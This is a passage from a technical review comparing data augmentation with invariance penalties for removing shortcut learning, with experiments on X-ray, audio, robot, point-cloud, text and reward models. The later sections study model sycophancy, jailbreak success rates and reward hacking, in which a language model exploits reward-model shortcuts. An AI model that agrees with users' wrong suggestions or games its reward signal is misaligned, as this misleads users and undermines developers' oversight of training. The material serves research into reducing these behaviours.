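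In a further experiment with the strongest link, Xing and colleagues added edited copies of images, with the view changed, to the training data. They made the copies with one version of their generator and audited the classifier with a separately adapted version. The flip rate was 11.5%, compared with 59.3% after ordinary training. Repeating examples of the rare combinations gave the highest AUC on real images (0.734, against 0.712 for the edited copies) but left the flip rate at 46.8%, so choosing by AUC alone would have left about four times as many flips.

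This is good evidence that augmentation can remove most of a shortcut without a penalty. The safeguard is only partial, however, because the two generators have the same design and were trained on the same collection of X-rays, so they may share some faults. Changing the view may also have altered signs of effusion. In tests of one version of the generator, a separate classifier's output matched the original effusion status in only 72.6% of images after the view was changed, though that classifier also misclassifies some real images.

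The result also depends on the evaluator. When Xing and colleagues edited the effusion itself, the measured share of successful edits ranged from 32.0% to 47.2% across six classifiers applied to the same images. The classifiers ranked the generators in largely the same order, so comparisons made with one evaluator are more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Controls matched for the size of the edit

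A large edit may disrupt a model regardless of which feature it changes. Xu and colleagues found this when they tested MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for silent videos. They used 24 real videos with three random seeds each, and used the same seed for the original and edited versions. A separate audio model then classified each generated sound.

Turning the video greyscale changed the sound class in 62% of cases, and swapping its colour channels changed it in 54%. Even a 2% increase in brightness changed it in 22%. Xu and colleagues also added random noise with the same average squared pixel change as each colour edit. Noise matched to the greyscale edit changed the class in 60% of cases, and noise matched to the colour swap changed it in 65%, so the results for the colour edits may not mean that MMAudio relies heavily on colour.

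The sensitivity to colour could therefore be part of a general sensitivity to altered pixels. Given the control, the 62% figure is not evidence of a colour shortcut, though one could still exist, because noise and greyscale could cause similar numbers of flips for different reasons. In the X-ray audit, the control edits were not matched for size, but the same generator changed the view at every level of bias, so edit size is unlikely to explain why flips increased.

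Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned MMAudio for 1,500 steps on 18 videos, with a penalty on the difference between its output on a recoloured video and the original model's output on the unedited video. They tested it on 12 other videos. The table shows how often each edit changed the sound class.

| Edit | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 70.8% | 54.2% |
| Colour-channel swap | 62.5% | 63.9% |
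| Random noise | 83.3% | 70.8% |
| Time reversal | 58.3% | 43.1% |

Sensitivity to greyscale fell but sensitivity to the colour swap did not, so a test with greyscale alone would have looked like a success. Sensitivity to noise and time reversal fell by about as much as sensitivity to greyscale. Time reversal changes the motion, which should affect the sound, although the ideal rate is not 100% because a reversed video of a drummer still shows drumming. The model's sounds for different videos remained as far apart as before, so it had not collapsed into making one sound for everything.

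Comparing a model's response to a nuisance edit with its response to a relevant one, as Vlontzos and colleagues did with their ratio, helps to detect this general dampening. Greyscale caused 1.21 times as many flips as time reversal before fine-tuning and 1.26 times as many afterwards, so by this measure the penalty did not reduce MMAudio's relative dependence on colour.

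## Matched comparisons in vision and robotics

Recent experiments that train a model on the same edited copies with and without a penalty mostly test general robustness. The property that the edits change, such as the lighting, never predicted the right output in training, so using it would not have improved the model's predictions. This makes it a nuisance feature rather than a spurious one. These experiments have better controls than those with a spurious feature, but only the latter test whether a penalty removes a shortcut.

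### Three versions of one robot model

*PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) studies world action models, which control robots. Such a model receives a camera image and an instruction, and predicts the next stretch of video and the movements the robot should make. It has one stream of layers for video and another for actions, and the action stream reads from the video stream at every layer. The video stream must track lighting and texture to predict the coming frames, but the action stream should ignore them.

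One experiment compared three versions of a model called Fast-WAM, all trained on the same demonstrations of simulated robot tasks with the same schedule. The baseline saw the original clips. The augmented version saw clips with random changes, such as altered brightness or colour, or added noise, blur or fog, and learned to predict the original movements from them. The third version saw clips altered in the same way and was also trained with an alignment loss.

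The alignment loss uses a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the weights in training. The teacher reads the original clip while the model in training, the student, reads the altered one. The loss is

L_align = −(1/K) Σ cos(g(hₖ), tₖ)

K is the number of units the action stream uses to represent the planned movement. For unit k, hₖ is the student's activation vector at layer 8 and tₖ is the teacher's at layer 20. A small network, g, translates between the two layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, so L_align is lowest when the student's representation of the altered clip matches the teacher's representation of the original. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the altered clip plus λ · L_align, with λ = 0.05. The teacher and g are used only during training.

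To test the three versions, Zou and colleagues put the simulator in the same state twice and changed only how the scene looked. They compared the resulting activations, scaled by how much the activations change between different moments of a task. They also carried out both predicted movements and measured the distance between the positions the arm reached. The sensitivity and drift figures below are for kinds of change absent from training, such as new backgrounds and camera positions. Success is averaged over five kinds of visual change.

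| Measure | Baseline | Augmentation | Augmentation and alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of the action stream | 0.486 | 0.189 | 0.075 |
| Sensitivity of the video stream | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.455 |
| Drift of the arm | 16.42 mm | 11.24 mm | 6.21 mm |
| Task success | 69.6% | 79.0% | 83.1% |

Augmentation alone produced about 70% of the total improvement in success and in action sensitivity, but only half of the improvement in drift. It also generalized less well to new kinds of change, cutting drift by 42% for changes seen in training and 32% for unseen ones, while the version with alignment cut it by 66% and 62%.

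The action-sensitivity figures probably make the alignment loss look better than it is, because they come from layer 8, which this loss trains directly. Drift doesn't have that problem. The two augmented versions are also slightly mismatched, because augmentation-only training used only altered clips, whereas the teacher gave the third version indirect access to the originals.

### Tracing the remaining sensitivity to the robot's movements

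Augmentation made the middle layers of the video stream less sensitive to appearance, but it made layers 21 to 25, out of 30, more sensitive than the baseline's. A network can encode appearance without using it in its output, so Zou and colleagues tested whether these layers affected the robot's movements. They ran the model on the original view, replaced the video activations in one band of layers with those from the altered view, and recalculated the movement with the same random noise. Any change in the movement had to come from the replaced activations.

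For layers 21 to 25, the swap changed the augmented model's movement 84% as much as the baseline's. With alignment, the figure was 35%. This is good evidence that augmentation left appearance information where the action stream still used it. The 16% reduction from augmentation doesn't measure the change in the model's overall dependence, because the swap tests only one band of layers, in a mixed state that never arises in normal use. Augmentation reduced overall drift by twice that proportion.

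The alignment loss was applied only to the action stream, but it also made the video stream less sensitive to appearance, because the action stream's training signal passes back through the video activations it takes as input. Aligning the action stream alone gave 83.1% success, compared with 81.6% for the video stream alone and 80.7% for both. Zou and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to a conflict between the two tasks, since a video stream that was insensitive to appearance could not predict the next frames.

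### Gains without a difference in appearance

Besides seeing a different appearance from the student, the teacher in the alignment loss receives a less noisy version of the future frames and supplies its target from a deeper layer. Earlier work on image generators had found that both of these differences help training by themselves. Zou and colleagues therefore trained a version that kept them but gave the teacher and the student the same appearance. This version raised success from 79.0% to 81.3% when added to augmentation and from 69.6% to 71.6% when added to the baseline.

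Of the 4.1-point gain over augmentation, 2.3 points therefore did not depend on comparing an altered clip with its original. The other 1.8 points are the best estimate of what that comparison added. This difference was 3.6 points on new object layouts and 2.5 on sensor noise, with a loss of 0.7 on new backgrounds. The results do not include figures for variation between training runs, so the 1.8-point difference could partly be chance. The drift and swap tests did not include the version without an appearance difference, so it is unclear how much of the fall in drift was also due to something other than the comparison.

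The largest improvements in *PICA-WAM* come from comparisons without an augmentation-only arm. For example, on a real robot under coloured lights and on a new tabletop, success rose from 33.1% to 67.5% over 160 trials per model. That gain combines the effects of the edits and the alignment loss. A stronger pretrained model already succeeded in 92.8% of simulated tests. With the edits and the alignment loss, it reached 93.3%, but its success with changed camera positions fell from 90.6% to 86.7%.

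### Ten networks for three-dimensional shapes

Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027), in *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, ran a similar control on ten network designs. The networks classify objects from point clouds, the sets of points in space that depth sensors record. Their invariance loss compares each object's final internal representation, z(x), with the representations of a rotated copy, a noisy copy and a copy with part of the surface hidden:

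L = classification loss on x + λ Σ (1 − cos(z(x), z(x̃)))

The sum runs over the three copies x̃, and λ is 0.5. The control had no invariance term. It used the same three kinds of edit, and about the same number of edited views, for ordinary augmentation. All the networks were then tested on a separate benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption.

Average accuracy on the corrupted shapes was 72.1% for the baseline, 72.1% with augmentation and 74.0% with the invariance loss, but results varied widely between designs. The invariance loss beat augmentation by 7.6 points for PointNet and 6.1 for PointMLP, while augmentation was 4.5 points better for PointNet++ (84.6% against 80.1%). The loss did better than augmentation for seven of the ten designs. For four of those seven, both methods reduced accuracy below the baseline, and the loss reduced it less.

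Chowdhury and colleagues trained each network once per method in this control. In a separate test with three training runs, PointNet++ averaged 82.3% with the invariance loss and varied by about 2 points, so the 80.1% in the comparison came from one of its weaker runs. A rough calculation from the ten differences puts the invariance loss ahead by 1.9 points on average, with a standard error of 1.5, so the true average advantage could well be zero.

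The results by type of corruption show a clearer pattern. The changes are in percentage points, averaged over the ten designs.

| Corruption | Baseline accuracy | Change with augmentation | Change with invariance loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces missing, as in a lidar scan | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Occlusion | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
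| Added background points | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Upsampling | 75.3% | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |
| Distortion (average of three kinds) | 78.9% | −5.7 | −0.8 |

Both methods helped most with missing surfaces and occlusion, where the baseline often failed. The edits had also hidden part of the object. Augmentation improved results there at least as much as the invariance loss did, so the edits account for these improvements. Neither method helped with added background points, which none of the edits resembled, even though the baseline had the most room to improve there. These results fit the view that either method can fix only the weaknesses that the edits cover.

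The invariance loss did better mainly because it did less damage elsewhere. It lowered accuracy on rotation, shear and distortion by about 1 point, while augmentation lowered it by more than 5. But augmentation also trained the classifier on labels for every edited copy, while the invariance loss used labels only for the unedited inputs. The smaller decline may therefore have come from not training the classifier directly on difficult copies, rather than from the penalty. A third arm that combined labelled copies with the penalty would separate these explanations.

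A drop in accuracy that seems to come from an invariance penalty can come from the augmentation instead. RISurConv's accuracy on clean shapes fell from 89.2% to 75.3% with the penalty, but it fell further, to 73.2%, with augmentation alone. In an earlier series of runs, raising λ gradually over the first ten passes through the data restored normal accuracy.

### Earlier comparisons on photographs

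Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, asked whether augmentation makes a network's internal layers invariant. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with random changes to geometry, brightness and contrast. Its internal layers were no more stable under these changes than the raw pixels were, relative to the differences between separate images. Adding a penalty on the distance between the activations for copies of the same image made the layers increasingly stable with depth, except for the last. The penalty added about 10% to the training time, and accuracy changed little, from 91.5% with augmentation alone to 92.2%.

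In *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml measured accuracy under the most damaging edit of each image instead of a random one, with rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to 3 pixels. On CIFAR-10, adding an invariance penalty to augmentation or to training on worst-case edits cut the relative error by about 20% without extra computation. Training on random edits with the penalty did about as well as training on worst-case edits without it, and needed much less computation.

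The most closely matched comparison is in Botev, Bauer and De (2022), *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*. They trained on several randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image per step and averaged the losses, with or without a penalty on the divergence between the predictions for every pair of copies. They tuned the learning rate and the length of training separately for each method. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 74.1% with one copy per step, 75.0% with 16 copies, and 75.9% with 16 copies and the penalty. Results varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points across five runs. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the penalty raised accuracy from 79.3% to 80.1% in a single run. These gains are close to the gain Yang, Dong and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 with a smaller training set.

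Another experiment by Botev and colleagues shows how much the ordinary loss already encourages invariance. They averaged the network's raw outputs for the 16 copies, before converting them to probabilities, and calculated one loss from that average instead of averaging the 16 losses. This loss is exactly that of the normalised geometric mean of the 16 predictions, so the method drops the disagreement term that acts as augmentation's built-in penalty under cross-entropy.

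With only the built-in penalty, accuracy was 75.0%. Removing that penalty lowered accuracy by 10.7 points, to 64.3%. Using only the explicit penalty gave 75.9%, the same as using both, so adding the explicit penalty to the built-in one raised accuracy by 0.9 points. This strongly supports the view that augmentation already acts as a penalty, at least for mild edits such as crops and flips.

### What robustness tests can show about shortcuts

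In the linear example, using the spurious feature lowered the loss because the feature carried information about the label noise. The features edited in robustness tests carry no such information, so any remaining dependence on them must come from limited data, unfinished training or the limits of the network.

Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml proved that, with unlimited data, the predictor that does best under worst-case edits also does best on ordinary data, so invariance does not reduce accuracy. Their theorem assumes that different versions of the same underlying image have the same probability of each label. Slightly rotating a photograph of a dog meets this condition. The coloured digits violate it, because a red 7 and a green 7 have different label probabilities in the training data.

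Robustness tests can still show how completely each method removes a model's reliance on a feature that doesn't help lower the training loss, and whether the effect extends to new kinds of edit. For example, the swap test showed that the robot model still used appearance information after training with augmentation, even though appearance didn't help to predict the movements. Augmentation would probably not do better if appearance also predicted the right movement, but Zou and colleagues did not test that case. A gain in accuracy on a robustness test also doesn't show that a penalty would remove reliance on a spurious feature that lowers the training loss.

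### Penalties tested on real shortcuts

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, tested a penalty on data with deliberate spurious correlations. Their method, CoRe, forms groups of images that share a label and an identity, such as several photographs of one person, or an image and its edited copy. It penalises the average variance of the model's output within groups:

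C = (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)²

Here m is the number of groups, nⱼ is the number of images in group j, f̄ⱼ is the average output for that group, and the inner sum runs over the group's images. An image that is alone in its group adds nothing to the penalty. The comparison model was the same network trained on the same images without using the grouping.

In one experiment, the network had to detect whether people in photographs were wearing glasses. The researchers compressed the photographs with glasses to a lower quality, a difference barely visible to a person, and added copies of 5,000 of these photographs at slightly different compression levels. When the test photographs reversed the link between quality and glasses, the error was about 65% without the penalty and 13% with it.

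The copies had the same low range of quality as the other photographs with glasses, so poor quality still predicted glasses in the combined data, and augmentation did not help. The small differences within each pair were still enough for the penalty to discourage the network from responding to compression at all, and the effect extended to the high-quality photographs. A fairer test of augmentation would have varied the quality of both classes equally, so that quality no longer predicted glasses. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can work with edits that are too weak for augmentation, but it doesn't compare the two methods at their best.

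A task with horses and elephants showed the same thing. Adding 250 greyscale copies of elephant images did nothing to weaken the link between grey and elephant, because elephants are already nearly grey. When the test images showed grey horses and reddish-brown elephants, the error was just over 50% without the penalty and about 30% with it. On images with normal colours, the network without the penalty did better, with an error of 24% against about 30%.

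CoRe also worked with natural pairs, although less well when the paired images differed in many ways. With different photographs of the same person instead of recompressed copies, the error in the glasses task was 28%. Another task used simple drawings of adults and children, with the children moving more in the training images. With 50 pairs in a training set of 20,000, CoRe cut the error from 41% to 9% on test images where the adults moved more. More pairs would not have helped the ordinary network, because each pair repeated the link between age and movement.

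Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also derived a meaning for the penalty weight. For a version of CoRe that penalises the standard deviation of the loss within groups, they showed that, when shifts in the nuisance features are small,

worst loss under shifts of size ξ ≈ ordinary loss + √ξ · penalty

The size ξ is a squared distance, measured relative to how much the features already vary within groups. Choosing λ = √ξ protects approximately against shifts up to that size, so protecting against shifts twice as far requires doubling λ. The approximation may fail for large shifts.

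A more recent benchmark compares penalties with rebalancing the data, but doesn't use counterfactual pairs. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, built training sets in which a spurious feature matched the label in 95% of images. The features were stroke thickness for handwritten digits, the patient's sex for chest X-rays and an artificial filter for eye scans. Rebalancing weakened the link by repeating examples of the rare combinations of feature and label. The penalties split the network's representation into one part for the label and one for the spurious feature, and reduced the statistical dependence between them. One penalty was based on distance correlation, which is zero only when two quantities are independent. The table shows the AUC for this penalty on test sets that reversed the link.

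| Training | Digits | Chest X-rays | Eye scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Penalty | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Rebalancing and penalty | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

On the X-rays, the penalty had almost no effect until rebalancing had weakened the link, and then it added only 0.01. On the eye scans it added 0.08, but results with rebalancing alone varied by about 0.09 between training runs, so the penalty's more reliable benefit may be that it makes results more consistent.

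The penalty had a larger effect on the networks' internal representations. After rebalancing alone, a simple classifier could still identify the spurious feature from the part of the representation meant for the label, with 84% accuracy for the digits, 67% for the X-rays and 80% for the eye scans. Adding the penalty reduced its accuracy to between 52% and 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. For the digits and X-rays, removing this information hardly changed the AUC, so the networks had probably made little use of it after rebalancing.

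Another penalty in the benchmark did not need rebalanced data. It uses a second network to estimate the mutual information between the two parts, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Alone, it reached 0.98 on the digits, 0.85 on the X-rays and 0.97 on the eye scans. The second network needed several updates for each update of the main one, which made training considerably slower.

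## Matched comparisons in language and reward models

In text, a program can often change a nuisance feature by swapping one word for another. Garg and colleagues used such swaps in 2018 to compare three remedies in toxic-comment classifiers. They trained small networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and words such as "gay" appeared relatively often in the toxic ones.

The first remedy, blindness, replaces every identity term with one shared token, so the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions. The others are augmentation with swapped terms and counterfactual logit pairing, an invariance penalty that adds

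λ · |g(x) − g(x̃)|

to the loss for each original, where g is the classifier's score in log-odds. The table shows how much the predicted probability of toxicity changed, on average, when the researchers swapped identity terms in nontoxic comments from another forum. Each figure averages ten training runs.

| Training | Terms used in training | Terms kept out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 |
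| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 |

On the terms used in training, the penalty with λ = 1 removed 95% of the gap, compared with 9% for augmentation. On simple, non-toxic made-up sentences, augmentation increased the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. The AUC stayed between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method, so none of them made the classifier worse at ranking comments overall.

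Augmentation seems to have done so little because the original comments still linked some terms to toxicity, much as the original digits still linked colour to the label. It lowered the toxicity score of "Some people are gay" from 0.98 to 0.82 and raised that of "Some people are straight" from 0.02 to 0.11, so the classifier kept most of the difference. The penalty with λ = 5 gave both sentences a score of 0.14. Blindness gave both 0.61 and would have flagged both as toxic.

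This is strong evidence for the penalty on the terms the swaps covered. On the other terms, no method cut the gap by more than about a sixth. The comparison is also not fully matched, because the penalty used the copies without their labels. Garg and colleagues did not test the penalty together with labelled copies.

### Variable names in causal questions

Yu ran the fully matched version on pretrained language models and got a different result. The questions ask for a conclusion from stated probabilities, such as whether an alarm is more likely to ring than to stay silent, given how often a husband sets it. The edit replaces "husband" and "alarm" with X₂ and X₃ throughout and leaves the numbers and the correct answer unchanged. Yu measured the lexical gap, which is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the edited copies.

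The training data were 1,500 questions from a collection called CLadder. Yu's method, Vernier, minimises

ℓ(x) + ℓ(x̃) + β · ½[KL(p‖p̃) + KL(p̃‖p)]

where p and p̃ are the model's probabilities for the allowed answers (such as yes and no) to the original and the copy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Yu set β to 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5 in L_pen because Yu adds the two losses instead of averaging them. Setting β to 0 gives augmentation-only training on exactly the same pairs.

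The table shows the gap in percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions from each of three collections. Training did not use CRASS or e-CARE. The dropout penalty compares two passes over the same original, with different units randomly switched off in each, and uses no edited copy.

| Training | CLadder | CRASS | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 34.0 | 23.0 |
| Originals | 9.5 | 28.0 | 23.5 |
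| Originals and dropout penalty | 18.5 | 25.5 | 22.0 |
| Originals and copies | 1.0 | 27.0 | 20.0 |
| Originals, copies and Vernier's penalty | −2.0 | 25.0 | 17.5 |

On CLadder, training on the copies without a penalty closed most of the gap, while training with a penalty but without the copies more than doubled it. The methods are hard to compare on CLadder, though, because the untrained model's gap was only about 2 points on a larger sample of 1,000 questions, so the unseen collections are more informative.

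Yu therefore repeated the CRASS test on all 274 questions. The untrained model had a gap of 34.3 points, which augmentation cut to 18.2 and the full method cut to 23.4. Augmentation did better mainly because the model trained with it answered more of the edited questions correctly, 70.8% against 63.9%. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the penalty did better, cutting the gap from 27.7 points to 16.4, compared with 17.5 for augmentation.

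The 5.2-point advantage of augmentation in the smaller model is weak evidence that the penalty did harm. It comes from one training run per method, and 74 questions account for nearly all of it. On the other 200 questions, the gaps in this comparison were 24.0 and 24.5. Yu's ablation table lists 27.0 and 25.0 for the same questions, so results for one method can differ by 3 points. It is safer to conclude that the penalty made no consistent difference to the gap on CRASS.

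### Closer probabilities without a smaller gap

The penalty did make the model's answers to the two versions more alike. Yu measured the average absolute difference between the final-layer answer probabilities for an original and its copy. It was 0.155 before training, 0.074 with augmentation, and 0.028 with both augmentation and the penalty, so adding the penalty removed more than half of the difference that remained with augmentation alone.

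Both results can be true because the lexical gap, like the flip rate, doesn't reflect changes in probability that leave the answer the same. If a penalty moves the correct answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.83 on an original and from 0.75 to 0.82 on its copy, the disagreement falls from 0.15 to 0.01 but the gap stays the same. The gap is also a signed difference, so errors on originals can cancel errors on copies.

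The two measurements also used different questions. Yu measured disagreement on held-out CLadder questions, which resemble those in the training pairs, while the 274 questions came from CRASS. A penalty can bring answers closer together on the kind of question it was applied to without doing so on other kinds.

Broadening the training data had a much larger effect than the penalty. When Yu added CRASS and e-CARE questions to the training pairs, the CRASS gap fell to 5.5 points for both model sizes. The style of placeholder also mattered. After training with names like X₁, the 14-billion-parameter model had a gap of 14.5 points on CLadder when tested with names like VAR_A, up from 8.5 before training.

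### Training a model to ignore a user's opinion

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to reduce it. Both start from a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt that adds a cue like "I like answer A".

Bias-augmented consistency training works like augmentation. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then fine-tune it to give that answer to the wrapped prompt, so the model itself supplies the label for the edited copy. Activation consistency training is an invariance penalty on the internal layers. It minimises

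average over layers and positions of ‖h(x̃; θ) − h(x; θ₀)‖²

where x is the clean prompt, x̃ is the wrapped one, h is the model's activation vector, and θ₀ is the model's weights before this training. The average covers only the text that follows the cue and appears in both prompts, because training on every position made the model behave erratically.

The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong suggestion.

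| Model | Before | Fine-tuning on own answers | Activation penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |

The two methods did about equally well, averaging 76.9% and 77.3% across the five models. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the penalty barely changed.

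Fine-tuning Gemma 3 4B on its own answers increased the distance between its activations on the two prompts, while the activation penalty hardly improved its fit to those answers. So a model can become less sycophantic while its internal layers become more sensitive to the cue. This fits Sevetlidis's argument that internal sensitivity to a cue does not prove that the model relies on it.

The activation penalty also fell well short of what matching activations could achieve. Before training, Irpan and colleagues copied the clean prompt's activations into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt. When they copied every layer and position, the model avoided the wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 64% after training with the penalty.

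Only the experiments on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, tested the two methods together. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attacks' average success rate was 5.7% after fine-tuning on the model's own refusals, 38.1% with the activation penalty, and 6.6% with both. Adding the penalty to the augmentation-like fine-tuning therefore did not lower the success rate. Irpan and colleagues suspect that the penalty's weight was too small relative to the other loss to have an effect, so a better-balanced combination might work better.

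### Four methods on the same questions

Two papers from 2026 extended this family of methods. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* introduced penalties on two other internal quantities, the attention weights and the activations inside each layer's feed-forward block, and found them competitive with the earlier methods. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* instead uses reinforcement learning on sampled answers, rewarding a model for choosing the suggested answer about as often with the cue as without it. This makes it closest to a penalty on the outputs.

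Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four of these methods on the same 1,213 questions. They measured how often a wrong suggestion changed an answer the model had got right without it. On Gemma 2 2B, rate matching and fine-tuning on the model's own answers each removed at least three quarters of these errors, while the activation and attention penalties removed about half. On Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching removed nearly all of them and fine-tuning removed the least, though the gap between fine-tuning and the attention penalty could be due to chance.

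The ranking of the methods therefore depended on the model, and neither form of consistency training was better in general. The methods also differed in more than the penalty. Each used its inventors' choice of which weights to train and for how long, and fine-tuning on the model's own answers mixed in general instruction data.

A model can appear to resist cues because it favors one answer. After rate matching, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions when no cue was present, and a model that usually answers D will seldom follow a cue that names another letter. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the original model's answers to have roughly the same preference for D and used them as the baseline. Against that baseline, rate matching's improvement on new kinds of cue was close to that of fine-tuning on the model's own answers.

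All four methods had trouble with cues that the training did not cover. Every training cue came before the question. When the researchers moved the cue to the end of the prompt, the activation and attention penalties removed less than a tenth of the errors on either model, and fine-tuning made Llama slightly worse. Rate matching on Llama depended least on the cue's position. All four methods also reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones.

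To see where the remaining errors came from, Gupta and colleagues replaced the activations of a small set of attention heads, which earlier work had found to carry a cue's influence to the answer, with the activations those heads would have had without the cue. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the method and model, which was about as much as in the original models. Doing the same to random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. Training had weakened the cue's effect, but the cue still affected answers through the same heads.

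### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually train the reward model on pairs of answers in which a person preferred one. If r is the score, the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ converts log-odds into a probability. People's preferences often correlate with features such as length or formatting. If the reward model relies on such a feature, the language model will learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

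*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses data augmentation to reduce reward models' reliance on spurious features. Its method, Crome, creates two kinds of training pairs. For the first, it uses a language model to improve or worsen an answer in a single respect that should matter, such as factual accuracy, and labels the better version as preferred. For the second, it attaches two answers to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Two explanations of photosynthesis, for example, are equally useless as answers to a question about parking, so any difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant, such as length.

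With Δ for the difference between the two scores, the loss on a tied pair is

−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This loss is smallest when Δ = 0, where it equals log 2, and for small Δ it is approximately log 2 + Δ²/8. When the difference between two scores is small, training on a tie label is therefore approximately the same as penalising the square of that difference. For reward models that learn from comparisons, labelled augmentation can be equivalent to an invariance penalty on the output.

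With Gemma 2 9B, Crome scored 85.5% on RewardBench, a standard test of how well reward models pick the better answer. Ordinary training scored 79.1%, and RRM, an older augmentation method, scored 83.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version without the tied pairs, and every version with them did better. But leaving out the tied pairs removes both the extra data and the penalty, so this comparison can't show which of the two mattered.

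Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, constrain the reward model's internal representation instead of using edited copies. Their method, CausalRM, splits the representation into two parts and calculates the score from only one of them. A penalty limits how much information that part can hold. A second network is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the representation is trained to make this impossible. This is meant to put everything relevant in the part that determines the score and leave irrelevant features, such as length, in the other.

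To test for reliance on length, Yang and colleagues grouped the preferred answers to mathematics problems by length and calculated the average score in each group. The standard deviation of these averages was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 for a group-based penalty and 0.12 for ODIN, which gives length its own separate score, although the researchers had specified the feature to remove for both of the latter methods. The test compares different solutions rather than changing only the length of each one. Longer solutions may therefore also differ in quality, so an ideal reward model need not have a standard deviation of zero.

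To test sycophancy, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. This created a real shortcut, because when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one about 94% of the time. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30% of both kinds of answer. On test pairs from the same source, ordinary training reached 59.2% accuracy, 11.4 points lower than with clean training data. CausalRM reached 70.6%, a drop of 1.7 points, and the group-based penalty reached 67.1%.

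This is good evidence that a constraint on the representation can remove much of a simple shortcut without edited copies. But the phrase is only a stand-in for sycophancy, and augmentation would easily remove the model's reliance on it by adding the phrase to answers or deleting it at random. Yang and colleagues did not compare their constraint with this augmentation, and Srivastava and colleagues did not compare Crome with a constraint on the representation. The two projects also used different training data and tests, so the question of whether augmentation or an invariance penalty works better for reward models remains open.

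### Averaging over edits at test time

A developer can also leave the model as it is and use the edited copies when making a prediction. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, make one copy of the input for each value s of the spurious feature and average the model's predictions:

F(x) = Σ wₛ · f(x(s))

Here x(s) is the input with the feature set to s, and the weights wₛ add up to 1. Suppose a classifier gives a biography a 0.9 probability of describing an attorney when the subject is a man and 0.5 when the subject is a woman. With equal weights, the prediction is 0.7 for both versions, because each is averaged over the same two copies. This produces the averaged predictor f̄ from the squared-loss identity without any training.

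The invariance is exact if the developer knows the feature and all its values, the weights don't depend on the value in the original input, and the edits produce the same copies whichever version they start from. A program that swaps one fixed sentence for another can meet the last condition, but a language model that rewrites a biography may phrase the copies differently for different starting versions, so some dependence on the feature can remain.

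Averaging the predictions with equal weights makes the result invariant but not necessarily well calibrated. In Matton and colleagues' model of the data, the spurious feature shifts the correct log-odds by a fixed amount that depends on the feature's value. If a feature with two values matches the label 95% of the time, the shifts are +2.94 and −2.94. An input whose correct probability is 0.80 gets predictions of 0.987 and 0.174, which average 0.58. The average still rises whenever the correct probability rises, so it ranks inputs in the right order.

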